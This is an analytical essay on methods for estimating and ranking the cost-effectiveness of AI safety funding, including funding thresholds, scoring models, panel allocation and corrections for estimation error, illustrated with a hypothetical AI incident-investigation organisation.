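Threefold uncertainty is not unusual in this field. The forecaster's range for GovAI's effect on the chance of success was hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. When estimates are this rough, a tenfold difference between two organisations gives a funder little reason to be confident that one is better. Choosing the highest of many such estimates also introduces a bias called the optimizer's curse.

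In practice the guesses aren't equally uncertain. For the incident body, suppose the chances of access, of finding a cause and of adoption are each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, but the reduction in risk from a successful remedy is uncertain by a factor of 5. The gross estimate of 90 microdooms is then uncertain by a factor of 5.3. If the founders learned the first three exactly, that factor would fall only to 5. They should still ask developers about access, because the answer could stop the project, but it would be a waste to spend weeks deciding whether the chance of access is 0.5 or 0.55.

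The errors may not cancel, either, because a founder who is too optimistic about access is probably too optimistic about adoption. If each of the four guesses is 1.3 times the true value, their product is about 2.9 times the true value.

Subtraction causes more trouble because it can change the sign of the result. The body's net effect is 60% of its gross effect minus 20 microdooms of costs. The founders' estimate of the gross effect could plausibly be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the true gross effect is a third of the estimate, the net effect is −2 microdooms, which is mildly harmful. If it is three times the estimate, the net effect is 142 microdooms, which is excellent.

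### Average and marginal value

A funder with another million dollars to spend needs to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar. Estimates often give the average over all dollars spent instead, because it is much easier to think about what a whole field or organisation has achieved.

The average and marginal value of a dollar can differ greatly. In the illustration for the nonprofit sector, the average dollar does 10 times as much good as the marginal one. In a separate comment, Stein-Perlman values a year of the sector's work at about 50 billion times a marginal dollar, which would make the ratio 50 if the sector spends $1bn a year. He generally expects the ratio to be between 1.5 and 50. A funder who mistakes an average figure for a marginal one could therefore make a bigger error than in any of the guesses discussed so far.

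Some simple models of the AI safety workforce, made when about 350 people worked in the field, show how average impact can far exceed the median. If those people had together reduced existential risk by 10 percentage points, they would have averted an average of 286 microdooms each. But if a tenth of them accounted for nine-tenths of the impact, the median person would have averted only 31.

Neither number measures what one more person would add. One model assumes diminishing returns, with a field of 100,000 people eventually reducing the risk by 20 points, and gives 49 microdooms for an extra career. Another assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would steadily remove 10 points, and gives about 10. A training programme has an incentive to quote the 286 figure because it makes the programme look more effective. In the model with diminishing returns, the value of an extra person falls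 to about 5 microdooms once the field has 3,500 people, so an estimate that was right when it was made can later be badly wrong.

For a new organisation, the distinction depends on the size of the grant. An incident body needs some minimum budget to operate at all, so a funder deciding whether it should exist should look at what the whole grant would achieve. But the founders may be asking for more than the minimum. Suppose $6m would pay for a core team that delivers 28 of the 34 microdooms, and the other $4m would pay for a second team that adds six. The whole request averages 3.4 microdooms per million dollars, but the second team adds only 1.5 per million. A funder who can get 2 per million elsewhere should fund only the core team.

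### Where to set the bar

Funders can use a cost-effectiveness figure to decide whether to fund an organisation by comparing it with a threshold. Sempere collects several past answers to how much to pay for reducing existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. The best known came in 2021 from Linch Zhang, who worked as a grantmaker. He was comfortable funding anything that reliably achieved this reduction for $100m, which is 1 microdoom per million dollars. The incident body's cost-effectiveness figure is 3.4 times that threshold.

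That comparison understates the body's lead if money for AI safety achieved more in 2021 than it does now. If a dollar then achieved as much as four do today, the equivalent bar is 0.25 microdooms per million, and the body beats it by a factor of almost 14. Zhang warned in 2022 that his numbers were off the cuff and that he didn't want large decisions to rest on them. At least one other price list took its figures from his. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives the median of the bars its author collected, about 0.22 microdooms per million, but that median is less informative if several of the bars come from the same guess.

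Sempere reviews ten ways to set a threshold.

| Method | Does he recommend it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No | Nobody can rerun the world without the project |
| Shapley values | No | They would need a rerun for every combination of contributors |
| Natural experiments | No | Most projects have too few cases, though fellowships might have enough |
| Direct estimates of risk reduction | Maybe | They make comparison easy, but others may reject the guesses |
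| Comparing projects with each other | Maybe | It captures people's judgement, but slowly and opaquely |
| Intermediate outputs | Yes | Research insights are easier to judge than averted catastrophes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | They settle the clear cases |
| Other funders' bars | Not really | Those funders have their own constraints, and may be copying too |
| Expert intuition | In moderation | There is often nothing else, but it depends on the expert |
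| Scoring rubrics | No | Twice the score doesn't mean twice the value |

He then works out three thresholds. For the most demanding, he assumes that funders have $3bn to $15bn for existential risk, that the risk is between 7% and 30%, and that spending all the money to remove all the risk would be a good outcome. This gives an average of $5.4m per basis point of risk removed, and he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For the weakest, he imagines 10m to 100m people working for 5 to 50 years to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, which comes to about $3bn per basis point. He would immediately reject any project that costs more than that per basis point. The middle threshold is the cost of ordinary technical safety research, with a median of $26.7m per basis point.

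At $29m per basis point, the incident body easily passes the weakest test, narrowly misses the middle one, and fails the most demanding one by a factor of about five. The middle result is less clear than the other two because Sempere's benchmark is an average. He estimates what the AI safety community has achieved so far and divides by its cost. If the marginal dollar is even 1.5 times less effective than the average one, the benchmark rises to $40m per basis point and the body passes. He could reply that the best training programmes, such as MATS, probably do at least as well as the average.

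The choice of summary statistic matters even more. Sempere's model of technical research gives a median cost of $26.7m per basis point but a mean cost of about $94bn, because in a few simulated cases the research achieves almost nothing and each basis point becomes extremely expensive. The mean effect per dollar corresponds to about $7.4m per basis point, and this is the measure to use for maximising the expected reduction in risk. By that measure, ordinary research is about four times as good as the incident body.

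The most demanding threshold is out of date, since Sempere did the work behind it several years before he published it. The threshold becomes less strict as more money becomes available. If a tenth of the $370bn in Ransohoff's projection went to existential risk, and the risk were 15%, the same method would give about $25m per basis point. The body would then be only slightly below the level that deserves enthusiasm. A fall in AI share prices would make the threshold stricter again.

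People sometimes set a far looser bar by asking what a basis point is worth to humanity instead of what it costs to buy. Saving a life through the best health charities costs about $5,000. At that rate, with 7bn people alive, a one-in-10,000 reduction in extinction risk would be worth $3.5bn, and the incident body would look like a bargain at less than a hundredth of that price. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even if the chance of doom were only about 1%, society should be willing to spend at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. That supports far more government spending, but it doesn't help a donor with $10m choose between projects.

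Sempere compares the mistake to paying $6,000 for good headphones because they might be worth that much to him, when a shop sells excellent ones for under $500. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* similarly argues that a threshold doesn't help select the best charities if nearly all of them pass it or nearly all fail it.

Another set of estimates suggests that the incident body's founders are too optimistic. A researcher who compared existential risk work with malaria nets and animal welfare constructed twelve scenarios for a $100m project and judged how plausible each was. The best scenario that the researcher didn't dismiss as implausible reduced risk by 7.2 basis points per billion dollars, and the implausible ones started at 55. The founders claim 34, nearly five times the best plausible figure. A small organisation may find cheaper opportunities than a $100m project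 can, but the gap is large enough that the founders' inputs should be rechecked.

### Objections to calculating expected impact

Many experienced grantmakers don't rely on such estimates. Coefficient Giving uses explicit cost-effectiveness methods but acknowledges that they are most developed in global health. Even Stein-Perlman thinks most people are right to give numbers little weight in their decisions, since their calculations are often "terrible, much worse than mere intuition". He believes his own are better, but outsiders can't check this because he hasn't published the values he assigns to intermediate goals such as a safer American government.

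The obvious objection is that the inputs are invented. The figures 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 are opinions, so their product isn't a measurement, and a result of 34 sounds more exact than "somewhere between slightly harmful and very good". Founders can also adjust the inputs until the answer passes a funder's bar. If a bar of 4 microdooms per million became widely known, the incident body could pass it by raising its estimated chance of adoption from 0.30 to about 0.34, a change few reviewers could object to.

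In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued that a funder should combine an estimate with what is already known about how much good charities usually do, and give a rough estimate little weight. GiveWell had found that the more closely it examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it uncovered. With 8bn people alive, the body's 34 microdooms are equivalent to 272,000 lives in expectation, or about $37 a life. If Karnofsky is right, guesses that make an organisation look more than 100 times as cost-effective as the best health charities are probably wrong.

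*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* disputes his conclusion. There is a good case for this, because the record of health charities may be a poor guide to AI safety. Donors have looked for cheap ways to save lives from malaria for decades, so they would probably have found and funded anything that saved a life for $37. Far fewer people have looked for ways to reduce AI risk, so a large advantage for AI safety is more believable. But the $37 estimate is no more reliable, because it still rests on the founders' guess that a remedy would lower the risk by 0.1 points.

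### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some philosophers object to multiplying a small probability by a huge value. By that method, if the future could contain 10^52 lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it is worth more than curing every disease today. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction*, a dollar spent at the median funding bar would save 3 × 10^39 lives in expectation, though the post expresses doubt that reducing near-term extinction risk is astronomically valuable.

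It is hard to find a rule that avoids such conclusions without creating others. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, and recommend giving up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. It may be timid, and allow someone to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

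Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless option, which philosophers call fanaticism. As *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains, one way to reject it is to hold that a guaranteed benefit, however small, always beats a prize with some very low probability, however large. But if the probability is lowered from certainty to that level in small steps, then at some step no prize at the lower probability can be better than any prize at the slightly higher one, so a trivial difference in probability outweighs an unlimited difference in value. Barrett disagrees in *In Defence of Moderation*, where he finds it problematic to give up sure things of moderate value for actions that almost certainly won't work.

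The case for the incident body doesn't depend on this dispute. Its founders claim a 9% chance of getting a remedy adopted, and a net reduction in risk of about one in 29,000. People routinely act on much smaller probabilities, for example when they wear a seat belt on a short drive. If the estimate is right, the benefit to people alive today is enough to make $10m look cheap, without counting 10^52 future lives. A funder should be more suspicious of a proposal that has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and looks attractive only because of how many people might live in the future.

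Microdooms avoid part of the problem because they measure all projects in shares of the same future. Two people who disagree about whether that future contains 10^20 lives or 10^40 can still agree that one organisation averts twice as many microdooms as another. They may not agree about how a microdoom compares with a malaria net, because that depends on the size of the future. If every later century carried a 50% risk of extinction, surviving this one would add one more century on average, and if the later risk were 1%, it would add 99. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population to challenge the view that preventing extinction should come first for anyone who cares equally about present and future people.

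Deep uncertainty is a harder problem. Suppose the incident body's reports might also change how governments regulate AI, which could eventually either remove or add 500 microdooms of risk. If an assessor considers the two equally likely, they cancel out and can be ignored. But if the harmful effect has a 54% chance, the expected loss is 40 microdooms and the body's net effect falls from 34 to −6. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish 50% from 54%. An assessor could refuse to give a number, but the funder would still have to decide, and refusing the grant also has long-run effects that nobody can predict.

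### Where the numbers help

Rough estimates are more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. The reviewer of the GovAI estimate could point to a missing route to impact because the forecaster had written the steps down. If the forecaster had only called GovAI "highly promising", the reviewer would have had more trouble explaining any disagreement. Similarly, a sceptic of the incident body can accept its chances of access and adoption, reject the 0.1-point figure, and ask the founders for their evidence.

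Estimates also matter more when the options differ greatly in value. If a grantmaker finds a $1m project ten times as good as the funding bar, and the money would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar, the gain equals that of spending another $9m at the bar. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out that the gain is only $500,000 for a $1m project 1.5 times as good as the bar. Estimates are rarely precise enough to distinguish such a project from one at the bar, so a funder loses little by deciding these cases quickly.

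Narrow comparisons are more reliable because shared uncertainties cancel. Suppose a rival group would also investigate incidents and pursue the same kind of remedy. With the uncertainties assumed earlier, a funder who estimated the remedy's value separately for each group could be 75% sure of choosing the better one only if it looked about 11 times as good as the other. If the funder used the same value for both, it would need to look only 1.9 times as good. The funder can rank the two without knowing how much the remedy would reduce the risk, although that figure still matters for deciding whether to fund either.

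Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, rank video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. According to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, they multiply views, video length and the share of each video that people watch, then adjust for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits AI safety. The viewing figures are solid because they are easy to collect, but the three adjustments are matters of opinion. If each adjustment can range from 0.5 to 2, together they can change a channel's score by a factor of 64. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* finds the framework useful to an extent but calls for further criteria. Even with a perfect ranking of channels, a funder would still have to decide whether a thousand quality-adjusted viewer-minutes are worth more than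 a day of an incident investigator's time.

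## Ranking many candidates and correcting for error

A funder who spent two days estimating each applicant's impact would need 400 working days for 200 applicants, so grantmakers with that many candidates need a quicker method. They can score each candidate on several criteria, compare candidates in pairs, ask a panel, or trust one experienced person. Their estimates will contain errors whichever method they choose, and the top-ranked candidate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

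### Scoring hundreds of ideas

A weighted factor model is a scoring table. An assessor rates each candidate on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight that reflects how important the criterion is, and adds up the results:

*total score = sum over all criteria of (weight × rating)*

The fullest example in AI safety is from 2023, when Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities looked for new projects to launch. The team's *Existential Security Incubation* names five criteria: potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness, and "pilotability" (how easily founders could try the idea on a small scale). Three researchers rated about 300 ideas, spending roughly two minutes on each. They then asked one or two people they trusted in each field which of the top ideas looked especially good or bad. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the best 30, and another checked the reasoning.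 The exercise took about 100 hours. The team published 20 of the ideas and withheld some it thought too sensitive or risky to publicise.

The researchers guessed that there was a 40% chance they would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work, about the same rate as in their previous round. If they were right, and dropping one idea didn't affect the odds of dropping another, there was only an 8% chance that they would keep all of their top five. Checking all 20 ideas would have taken 100 to 200 hours, up to twice as long as the original exercise. One idea outside the top five was an ambitious database of AI incidents. The team knew that several organisations, including the OECD, had similar projects under way, but half an hour is too short to find out whether those would leave a gap.

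The impact rating measured what an idea would achieve if its founders carried it out extremely well, at about the 90th percentile. The team expected most of its impact to come from exceptional successes, and it rated the risk of harm separately. But this method can favour ideas that work only with exceptional founders. Suppose a campaign would be worth 100 if its founders were in the best tenth and 5 otherwise, while a training course would be worth 60 with founders in the best tenth and 40 otherwise. The campaign gets the higher rating, but its average value is 14.5 and the course's is 42. The method ranks ideas correctly only if the gap between excellent and ordinary execution is similar for every idea.

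When a reader asked to see the scores, a team member replied that the inputs were extremely uncertain and that people would rely too heavily on a ranked list from a respected organisation, however many warnings came with it. The team usually based cost ratings on a rough proxy, and impact ratings were "basically just a guess". Another reader asked whether the team knew why nobody had already started each project. The team hadn't explicitly considered this, though it would have been a good criterion, since it might have revealed competitors the team had missed or good reasons why nobody had started a project.

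By December 2023 the team had spent about 2.5 staff-years and produced one planned launch and one project that it ran itself. Snodin came to think the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice". He would have preferred to learn in depth what the leading people in AI risk thought, or to build up knowledge and contacts in one area, such as American AI policy, before looking for ideas there. The small number of launches is weak evidence for his view, because he blamed it mainly on problems that a better way of choosing ideas would not have solved: funders were more sceptical than he had expected, good founders were hard to find, and AI projects suited his team of generalists less well than other work.

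### How much depends on the weights

An assessor also has to choose the weights, usually without evidence for them. The table shows three invented candidates, rated from 1 to 5. The first total weights impact at 0.5, neglectedness and safety from harm at 0.2 each, and ease of piloting at 0.1. The second weights all four equally.

| Candidate | Impact | Neglectedness | Safety from harm | Ease of piloting | Total, impact at 0.5 | Total, equal weights |
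|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident investigator | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.9 | 3.25 |
| Training programme | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.75 |
| Advocacy group | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.25 |

With equal weights the training programme moves from last place to first, with no new evidence about it. If the other three weights keep their proportions, it leads whenever impact has less than a third of the total weight. An assessor should therefore try several sets of weights and see which comparisons hold. Under the same condition, the investigator stays ahead of the advocacy group for any weight on impact below 100%. But that result depends on the ratings. If a colleague gave the advocacy group a 2 for safety from harm instead of a 1, its total would rise to 4.0 and it would win.

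Adding up scores also lets a strength on one criterion make up for a fatal weakness on another. With the first set of weights, a project that would achieve almost nothing could get 3.0 by being neglected, harmless and easy to pilot. The advocacy group comes within 0.1 of first place even though the assessor gave it the worst possible rating for safety. A better method is to set minimum ratings for impact and safety, and add up scores only for the candidates that meet them.

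A small gap in scores can also hide a large difference in impact. If each extra point for impact meant three times as much good, the investigator's 5 would represent nine times the good of the training programme's 3. Few funders would give that up for a project that was easier to pilot, but weighting the criteria equally leads to that choice. Weighted scores are better for discarding the worst 250 of 300 ideas than for choosing among the best ten, whose totals will often be a few tenths apart.

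### Comparing candidates in pairs

Many people find it easier to say that one grant was three times as valuable as another than to put either on an absolute scale. In pairwise comparison, a judge makes a series of such statements and software turns them into a single scale. If A is worth three times B, and B twice C, then A should be worth six times C. If the judge says ten times when comparing A and C directly, the judgements are inconsistent, and the size of the inconsistency gives some indication of how uncertain they are.

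Nine grants make 36 pairs, but 300 ideas make 44,850, so a judge with a long list has to sort the candidates into groups and compare only some pairs. A reader of the Rethink Priorities list suggested asking many people for quick comparisons of past projects and using the results to calculate ratings like those of chess players.

In 2022 the forecaster who had estimated GovAI's impact tried pairwise comparison with six researchers with some knowledge of AI safety. They judged the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. Most of them valued the grants both by comparing pairs in an app and by building a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. They gave a best guess after seeing both sets of results, talked for an hour, and then estimated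 again.

For many grants, a researcher's 90% confidence interval under one method did not overlap with the same researcher's interval under the other. A commenter on the results also noticed a published range of 250 to 320 for a grant to which the same researcher had given a median of 35, on a scale where all nine grants were supposed to add up to about 100. Some researchers thought a grant might have done harm, which made ratios hard to use, because it makes no sense to say that one grant was three times as good as another with a negative value.

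After the discussion, the judges' ranges mostly overlapped. For the grant to GovAI, one researcher's range was 48 to 90, another's was −16 to 54, and a third's was 0.1 to 1,000. This is weak agreement, since a range as wide as the last one overlaps with almost anything. The judges may have moved closer because they shared what they knew, or because they didn't want to stand out. One participant thought the shift was mostly common sense and had little to do with comparing pairs. The forecaster had also given everyone a briefing that included personal opinions about the grants, and later regretted it because it might have influenced them.

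Several researchers did agree on the general pattern. They thought one grant accounted for most of the value and a number of others were close to worthless. If that is typical, a funder needs to identify the few best candidates and gains little by ordering the rest. The experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of people's time per grant, and the forecaster recommended slower methods for important decisions, such as modelling each grant's path to impact.

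### A panel that allocates money in turns

Scores and pairwise comparisons produce a ranking, but a funder also has to decide how much each candidate should get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does both with a method called the S-Process. Each member of a panel of "recommenders" enters three things for an applicant: how valuable its first dollar would be, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the value declines in between. Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving a small sum to the applicant where, by that recommender's estimates, the next dollar would do the most good. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, enters similar values for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each directs.

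Suppose one recommender has $200,000 for two applicants. The first dollar is worth 10 if it goes to A and 5 if it goes to B, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when an applicant has received $200,000. A gets the first $100,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 5. The two applicants share the rest, and A ends up with about $133,000 and B with about $67,000. But if A had convinced the recommender that it could use up to $400,000, the value of its next dollar would fall half as fast and it would get the entire $200,000. Applicants therefore have a reason to ask for a lot, and recommenders need to check whether a group could really spend the money well.

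Panels often look for consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the S-Process is instead meant to fund things that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can have it marked as controversial.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33m in recommended grants, of which 86% went to AI work according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Six of the twelve recommenders were in the main track and the others were in two smaller tracks for freedom and fairness, but all twelve could fund any eligible applicant. Principles of Intelligence, a research group, got about $1m from the three recommenders in the freedom track and $12,000 from the six in the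 main track.

The fund also created a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. This recommender contributed nearly three-quarters of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, which suggests that many panelists thought fairly well of FAR.AI but few were passionate about it.

These sums don't measure quality. A recommender may give nothing to a group they admire if another has already funded most of what it can use, because they then value the next dollar less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6m in 2025, most of it as a promise to match other donations. At least two of the three freedom-track recommenders, who supplied nearly all of this money, were the same in both years. The track had far more money in 2025, and the institute may also have needed more, so the thirtyfold rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about its work.

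A good argument for trusting the most enthusiastic recommender is that an unusual project may make sense only to the one who knows its subject, and averaging in eleven lukewarm opinions would get it rejected. But the most enthusiastic of twelve recommenders is also the most likely to have overestimated the project, which is the same problem as the unilateralist's curse. This approach works best when the recommender's enthusiasm comes from knowing something the others don't.

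They have little time to learn it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes his fourth time as a recommender. The fund expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, which leaves about nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants. He writes that nobody could keep that many applications in mind and that the process was "clearly breaking down". AI tools helped, but recommenders still had to return to every application several times, with little benefit.

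In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) warned that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. One was to give low priority to training programmes and other indirect work, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour such work. This is a sensible way to divide the labour if he is right, but if several recommenders make the same guess, a good training programme could end up with no supporter.

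Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in July 2026, uses the S-Process but lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field. Its first round was expected to give out about $20m. According to *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's announcement, donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away, and evaluators normally receive 2% of the money directed through them. An evaluator who guides $5m would earn $100,000, which should pay for much more than nine minutes per application. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors what they want to hear, since donors choose whose advice to follow.

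The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its panel's work to publish recommendations beyond what Tallinn will pay for. It offers them to other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Rethink Priorities withheld its scores because it feared that people would trust them too much. Donors could also trust the fund's list too much, but a donor who would otherwise choose by reputation is probably better off with it.

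### One grantmaker's judgement

Twelve recommenders with 30 hours each have 360 hours between them. A single grantmaker with the same 360 hours, about nine weeks of work, could reject most of the 200 applications within five minutes each and spend more than 30 hours on each of the best ten. That is enough time to interview the founders, call their former colleagues and ask a developer whether it would give them access. None of the recommenders could do this for ten applicants in 30 hours.

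An individual can also act faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has "speculators", trusted people who can approve an early grant without waiting for the panel. Most groups have the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. In 2025, organisations that the panel went on to recommend had received or been promised about $7.7m in such grants, and only $0.6m of that exceeded what the panel then thought they should get. This is limited evidence of good judgement by the speculators, because most of their grants were small enough that exceeding the panel's figure would have been difficult. The figures also leave out groups that a speculator backed and the panel turned down.

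Mowshowitz thinks donors do best where they have knowledge that others lack. If a project is good and looks good on paper, somebody has probably funded it already, so the impressive applications still short of money include many that other funders examined and rejected. A donor who has worked with a founder for years faces this problem less, because the donor knows why others overlooked the project.

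A single judge's mistakes are hard to see. When two members of a panel give very different values, they know that at least one of them is wrong and can discuss it. A lone grantmaker who misunderstands how AI developers make decisions may apply that misunderstanding to every application, and the ranking will still look consistent. A second person who rates only the ten finalists, without seeing the first person's views, would reveal much of this error with little extra work.

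### The optimizer's curse

Even an assessor with no bias will tend to overestimate the candidate they rank first. Suppose ten organisations would each do 100 units of good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, but the chance that at least one is too high is 99.9%, so the top candidate will almost always appear to be worth 150. A funder who picks it and later measures the result will find that it did only 100.

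The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Candidates do differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but some of its lead comes from luck in the estimate. The effect grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors, so it is especially strong for 300 ideas rated in two minutes each. It also favours the candidates that people know least about. A guess about a new research agenda can easily be wrong by a factor of 20, far more than a careful estimate for an established training programme could be, so guesses tend to fill the top of an uncorrected list.

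A fresh estimate of the winner can remove the effect if whoever makes it ignores the old one. If the assessor in the example estimated the top organisation again from scratch, the new figure would be as likely to be 50 as 150. Reviewing the original reasoning for mistakes is less effective, because a reviewer who starts from 150 will usually stay near it.

### Shrinking estimates towards the typical case

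The other remedy, which Karnofsky recommended, is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder already believed about such organisations. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Since the value of organisations can differ by large multiples, it is easiest to work with logarithms. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of organisations' true values, and *e* the standard deviation of the error in an estimate. If both follow the bell curve, then:

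*corrected multiple of the median = (apparent multiple)^(s² ÷ (s² + e²))*

Suppose *s* is 1, which means that half of all organisations lie within a factor of two of the median one. A hypothetical theory institute appears to be 20 times as good as the median, but its estimate has an error of 2. This means the estimate has only an even chance of being within a factor of about four of the truth, as it would if it came from multiplying four guesses, each uncertain by a factor of two. The exponent is 1 ÷ 5, so the corrected figure is the fifth root of 20, or about 1.8. A hypothetical DNA-screening project appears to be only five times as good as the median, but its estimate has an error of 0.5, which means an even chance of being within a factor of 1.4. Its exponent is 0.8, so its corrected figure is 3.6. The correction therefore takes the institute from four times as good as the screening project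 to about half as good.

These corrected figures are medians. A funder who wants to do the most good on average should use means, which are higher because the institute could have a very large impact. The means are 2.7 times the median organisation for the institute and 4.0 times for the screening project, so the screening project still ranks higher.

If every estimate were equally uncertain, shrinkage would leave the order unchanged, because it would raise every multiple to the same power. It would still affect whether any candidate is worth funding. If a funder's bar were three times the median, the institute's estimate would fall from far above the bar to below it.

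Shrinkage also can't recover good candidates that bad estimates have already eliminated. If the true values of 300 ideas had a spread of 1 and the quick ratings had an error of 2, the best idea would have only about an even chance of reaching the top 30. With an error of 0.5, it would almost always get there. A funder who relies on very quick ratings should therefore keep a longer shortlist or let a few trusted people bring back ideas that scored badly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly lets a recommender bring in an application that failed to get an early grant, though this rarely happens.

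The correction is smaller when the evidence is better. If two more assessors, working independently and with the same typical error, also judged the institute to be 20 times as good as the median, its corrected figure would rise from 1.8 to 3.6, the same as the screening project's. Three estimates based on the same conversation with the founders would not justify that increase, because their errors would be much the same.

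The formula does not work for organisations that might do harm, because a negative number has no logarithm. The incident body's net effect, for example, is slightly negative if its gross effect is a third of what the founders claim. An assessor can instead shrink the benefit and the harm separately, then subtract the harm from the benefit. If the benefit is more speculative than the harm, it will shrink more, and a project that looked good may turn out harmful on balance.

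### Where the prior comes from

The result depends on the assumed value of *s*. The table shows the result for different beliefs about how much organisations vary.

| Half of organisations are within this factor of the median | Theory institute, corrected | Screening project, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

A funder who thinks organisations are mostly alike should treat an estimate of 20 times the median as a likely mistake, while one who thinks a few are vastly better than the rest should take it more seriously and may prefer the institute. If the funder compares means instead of medians, the institute moves ahead at a lower factor in the left-hand column, about 2.4.

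One source for the prior is a field that people have measured better. Toby Ord looked at cost-effectiveness estimates for 108 health programmes in 2013 and found that the best was about 60 times as good as the median. That suggests a wide spread, but the figures were themselves estimates, and the best of 108 is exactly where the optimizer's curse should be strongest. Because the errors add to the apparent spread, an assessor has to remove them:

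*s² = (spread of the estimates)² − e²*

Suppose a funder's estimates for its applicants have a spread of 2.24. The true spread is 1 if the typical error is 2, and 2 if the typical error is 1. Two people with the same estimates can therefore hold very different priors if one trusts the estimates more.

A funder could learn the size of its errors by comparing old estimates with careful evaluations done years later. Rethink Priorities included independent evaluation of past grants among its 20 ideas. It was unsure how much easier this would be than judging new proposals, and said the people able to do it might be more useful as grantmakers. For AI risk, the later evaluations could at least check the intermediate steps. If founders had claimed an average 50% chance of getting access to developers and 20% of them got it, the funder would know how much to lower the next such estimate.

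People also disagree about which organisations count as similar. Karnofsky started from ordinary charities, among which very large advantages are rare. A defender of the theory institute could answer that research breakthroughs are worth far more than the typical project, so scientific laboratories or technology start-ups are a better comparison. Critics can reply that famous successes dominate such comparisons, and that most laboratories and start-ups achieve little. Both could be right, because widely spread results include many poor ones and a few enormous ones.

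The right amount of shrinkage also depends on the shape of the prior. The bell curve makes extreme values very rare, so the formula shrinks every estimate by the same power, however large. If exceptional organisations are more common than the bell curve implies, the funder should shrink very high estimates less. Hits-based funders effectively assume this, since they expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. Their records could support the assumption, but only if they count their failures as carefully as their successes.

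For AI safety, the prior also depends on what someone believes about AI. A person who thinks present safety methods will probably be enough should expect few organisations to be far better than the median, because there is less risk for any of them to remove. A person who expects catastrophe by default may think that nearly all organisations achieve nothing and that one or two could be decisive. The two would correct the same estimate differently, and they can't yet use records of past grants to find out who is right.

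A funder may also correct for the same error twice. A cautious assessor may already have lowered the chance of success because new organisations usually fail. If the funder then lowers the estimate again for the same reason, a good project could rank below one whose founders were less modest. Assessors should say whether they have already adjusted their estimates, and the funder should make sure every estimate has had the same correction before comparing candidates.

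## Choosing what to fund, in stages, and when to stop

A funder who has corrected every estimate still has to decide how to divide the money. The value of one grant often depends on the others, and some plans are cheap to test before anyone pays for the whole of them. Funding candidates in full, in order of rank, until the money runs out may therefore not be the best approach.

### From a ranking to a portfolio

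Suppose the top two candidates on the list are incident investigators, and each has a 30% chance of getting developers to adopt a remedy that would remove the same risk. If their chances are independent, funding both raises the chance of success to 51%, so the second adds 21 points. If they succeed in exactly the same cases, those where developers open their files, the second adds nothing. A group much further down the list could be a better choice for the second grant if it can succeed when developers refuse. Some candidates also make each other more valuable. For example, a campaign to force developers to share their logs is worth more if investigators are able to read them.

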